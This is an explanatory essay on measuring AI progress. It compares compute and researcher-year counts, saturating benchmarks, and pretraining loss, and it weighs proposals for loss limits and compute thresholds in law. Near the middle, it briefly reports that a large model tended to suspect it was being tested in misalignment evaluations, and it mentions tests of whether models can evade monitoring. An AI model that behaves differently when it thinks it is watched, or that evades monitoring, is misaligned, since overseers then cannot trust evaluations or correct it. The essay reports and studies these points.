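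## Would it be better to measure what AI systems can do?

An input count measures researchers' effort, which may have little to do with how close they are to their goal. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold by chemical means. A forecaster following Davidson's rule could have added up their researcher-years and given each 1% increase a small chance of success. The true chance was zero, because chemical reactions can't turn one element into another, but the forecaster could not have learned this from the count.

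AGI may also need ideas that nobody has had yet, which was Yudkowsky's main worry about forecasts based on the brain. Input counts include wasted work too, since a failed training run uses as many FLOP as a successful one of the same length.

These are good reasons to measure what AI systems can do instead. The best counterargument is that output measures are not good enough to replace input measures. None has an agreed scale that reaches AGI, and models eventually score too high on a test for it to measure further progress, whereas a count of FLOP can keep rising indefinitely.

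### How a test wears out

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, was useful for about five years. When researchers published it in 2020, GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, and random guessing would have earned 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

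A test that is too easy can hide progress. MMLU scores rose 42 points in the first three years and only 4 in the next two, but by METR's estimates, the time horizon of the best models grew from a few minutes to over two hours between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A test is also uninformative when it is too hard. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, so a model half as good and a model slightly better would both have scored about as well as guessing.

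The ECI reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks, so that harder ones can still distinguish between models when easier ones no longer do. Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, still separates the company's best models. Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and an unreleased model from November 2026 scores 186.3. The index works only as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks, which is becoming more difficult.

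In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The tasks METR now uses may explain why. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Timing one person on a task that takes a working week requires 40 hours of skilled work. Open-ended tasks often have no answer a computer can check, so experts have to grade the results.

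Even a good test may not show how useful a model is at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the time horizons predicted from models' ECI scores with internal data from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the conversion between the two scales, or from the kinds of work staff give to agents. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October, so forecasters can't correct for it by dividing by a constant.

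### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss has lost much less of its usefulness than other output measures. It is the measure of text prediction used in scaling laws, and developers take it before any reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

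Suppose a model reads a line of code that begins "for i in range". After "for", it gives "i" a probability of 0.5. It then gives "in" 0.8 and "range" 0.25.

loss = (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39)/3 = 0.77

The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two contain the same information. Lower is better for both.

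On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for tracking progress in prediction, because AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good text predictor. He wants developers to use loss to compare their models and to set shared limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

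Loss summarises broad ability in one number and does not saturate as easily as a benchmark, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning. It might also warn them of abilities that nobody has tested yet. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on other tasks when their loss was the same. That supports using loss instead of model size or compute, but the models it tested shared a design and training data, and models from rival companies don't.

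OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of its own code that the models had not trained on. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models typically give the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

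Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%. Nothing in the mathematics makes 50% special. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale, so loss, like the ECI, has no value that marks AGI.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range in early 2027, but at the old rate it would take about another year and a half.

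The sharp bend in the trend may be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that this explains the bend but notes that OpenAI had little unseen data to test on. He is also concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The newer models use longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so without a correction the figures would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

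### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's figures and explained why he would not base a limit on them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

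Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27 points. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have seen almost no progress in the first period and a great deal in the second, although the gains in ability were similar. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the first gain to reinforcement learning.

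Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. (Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so 0.279 can't be compared with OpenAI's numbers.)

GPT-4.5 is a problem for a limit on loss, because a limit of 0.89 would have blocked it and allowed the more capable o3. But GPT-4.5, unlike o3, was not trained as a reasoning model. Neither was GPT-4o, which had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 and scored 10 points lower. Loss therefore seems to predict ability fairly well among models with similar later training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

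Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much ability rises when loss stays the same. He used loss and release date to predict the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best such models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of the best models' progress (35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better prediction of text.

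The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which makes Ord's worry about code less serious. Ivanov infers that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the best closed models behave like open ones. Even that may overstate the slowdown, because a company that could no longer improve its pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

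### How a company could game a limit on loss

Companies have little reason to distort a measure that only researchers use, but they would have a reason if it were used to set a binding limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a measure could be distorted. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token that contains it. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test data makes the model's loss infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable.

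An auditor would notice that trick, but others are harder to catch:

- A company could change how its model splits text into tokens.
- It could train the model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words.
- It could change how training winds down at the end of the run, which affects loss but may not affect how good the model is after reinforcement learning.
- It could move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit doesn't apply.

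Some of these are also legitimate research choices, so even an honest auditor might struggle to say what counts as cheating. Kaplan adds that making loss look worse costs a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on an index like the ECI, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

Kaplan also worries that a limit would push companies towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, its smallest current model scored 3.19 and its largest scored 2.67, where lower is better. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

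Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit, since they expect auditors to catch blatant gaming and the rules to improve with use. They are more concerned that companies would keep finding better training methods without using them. If someone later relaxed the limit, models could quickly catch up with the old trend. During such a pause, loss would stay constant while researcher-years and experimental compute kept rising, so an input count would be a better guide to progress than loss.

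Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a score for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover more of what matters, but a forecaster would have several numbers to combine and no agreed way to weight them.

### Capable models with less compute than expected

In the same exchange, Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP of compute, and often considerably less, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

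This statement covers most of the released models, so the most capable ones may be exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) thinks it is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more compute. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But it covers only the training of individual models, so it leaves out the compute Anthropic spent on experiments.

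According to a note by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and that future models would be much bigger. Later models may well have been bigger, but most of this year's still used less than 10^26 FLOP. The record projected for the end of 2026, about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, is at least 25 times what these models used. Other companies may have trained models that large, but a developer clearly didn't need to match the record to advance the frontier.

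This is a serious problem for forecasts that use only the largest training run. Davidson's compute method counts only new records, so if a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP turned out to be AGI, the method would not have counted it as an attempt.

Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in ability. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any training run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

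In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives compute even more credit. He describes the new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, and observes that progress on them tends to go with access to compute. If he is right, total research compute could remain a good guide to the pace of the field, even though the size of a single training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

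### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers already use the size of a training run to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* defends such rules as a first filter. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. The threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford such large runs. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and averages 30% of its peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million and a run of 10^25 about $19 million. Crossing the threshold should only trigger a closer look, and regulators would then rely on tests of the model itself.

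*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, is the best-known case against thresholds. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She concluded that a fixed threshold would miss dangerous models, and that policymakers were too confident that they could predict how much compute would matter.

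Anthropic's disclosure supports her. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own can miss quite capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

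Defenders of the filter can answer that a missed model is a reason to lower the threshold rather than abandon it, but they would have to keep lowering it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2024 needs only about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, so Anthropic's proposal would roughly offset two years of progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold would have to fall to 10^24 by 2026. It would then apply to runs that cost about $2 million and would no longer exempt small developers.

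A compute threshold can also be combined with other criteria, such as a developer's revenue or its total spending on research. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. Compute is still useful as a first filter because a very large run is good evidence that a developer is trying to build a very capable model, though a small run is much weaker evidence that the model is harmless.

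### Checkable tasks and everything else

Measuring ability directly would avoid these problems only if the tests covered everything that matters, but tests favour work that is easy to check, and so does reinforcement learning. Choosing a good research direction, for example, is hard both to test and to train because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

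METR's new tasks give some direct evidence of this. When it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised by the weakness on open-ended tasks and thinks much more work is needed to understand it. Two kinds of task are a small sample, but they come much closer to testing a researcher's judgement than most coding problems do.

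For this reason, an index can easily exaggerate general progress. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on six checkable kinds of work and stays at 50% on four others. The average across all ten rises to 74%, but an index made only of the checkable kinds rises to 90%. Cunningham and colleagues describe this gap between narrow and broad abilities.

Pretraining loss depends less on which tasks someone chose to test, because the text it is measured on can cover almost any subject. But predicting a lawyer's next word is not the same as giving good legal advice. Loss is also an average over all the words in the text, and most of them are ordinary words that have little to do with difficult judgements. A model's loss could therefore fall a long way while the model remained unable to do some of the jobs that AGI would have to do.

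The inputs give no better indication of how general a model is. A developer can use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that does little besides write code, or one that does many kinds of work moderately well. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of these systems is not directly comparable to a human's, and that they don't need to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous. A system could therefore fall short of AGI because it lacks a few abilities that most people have, and still transform AI research and much of the economy.
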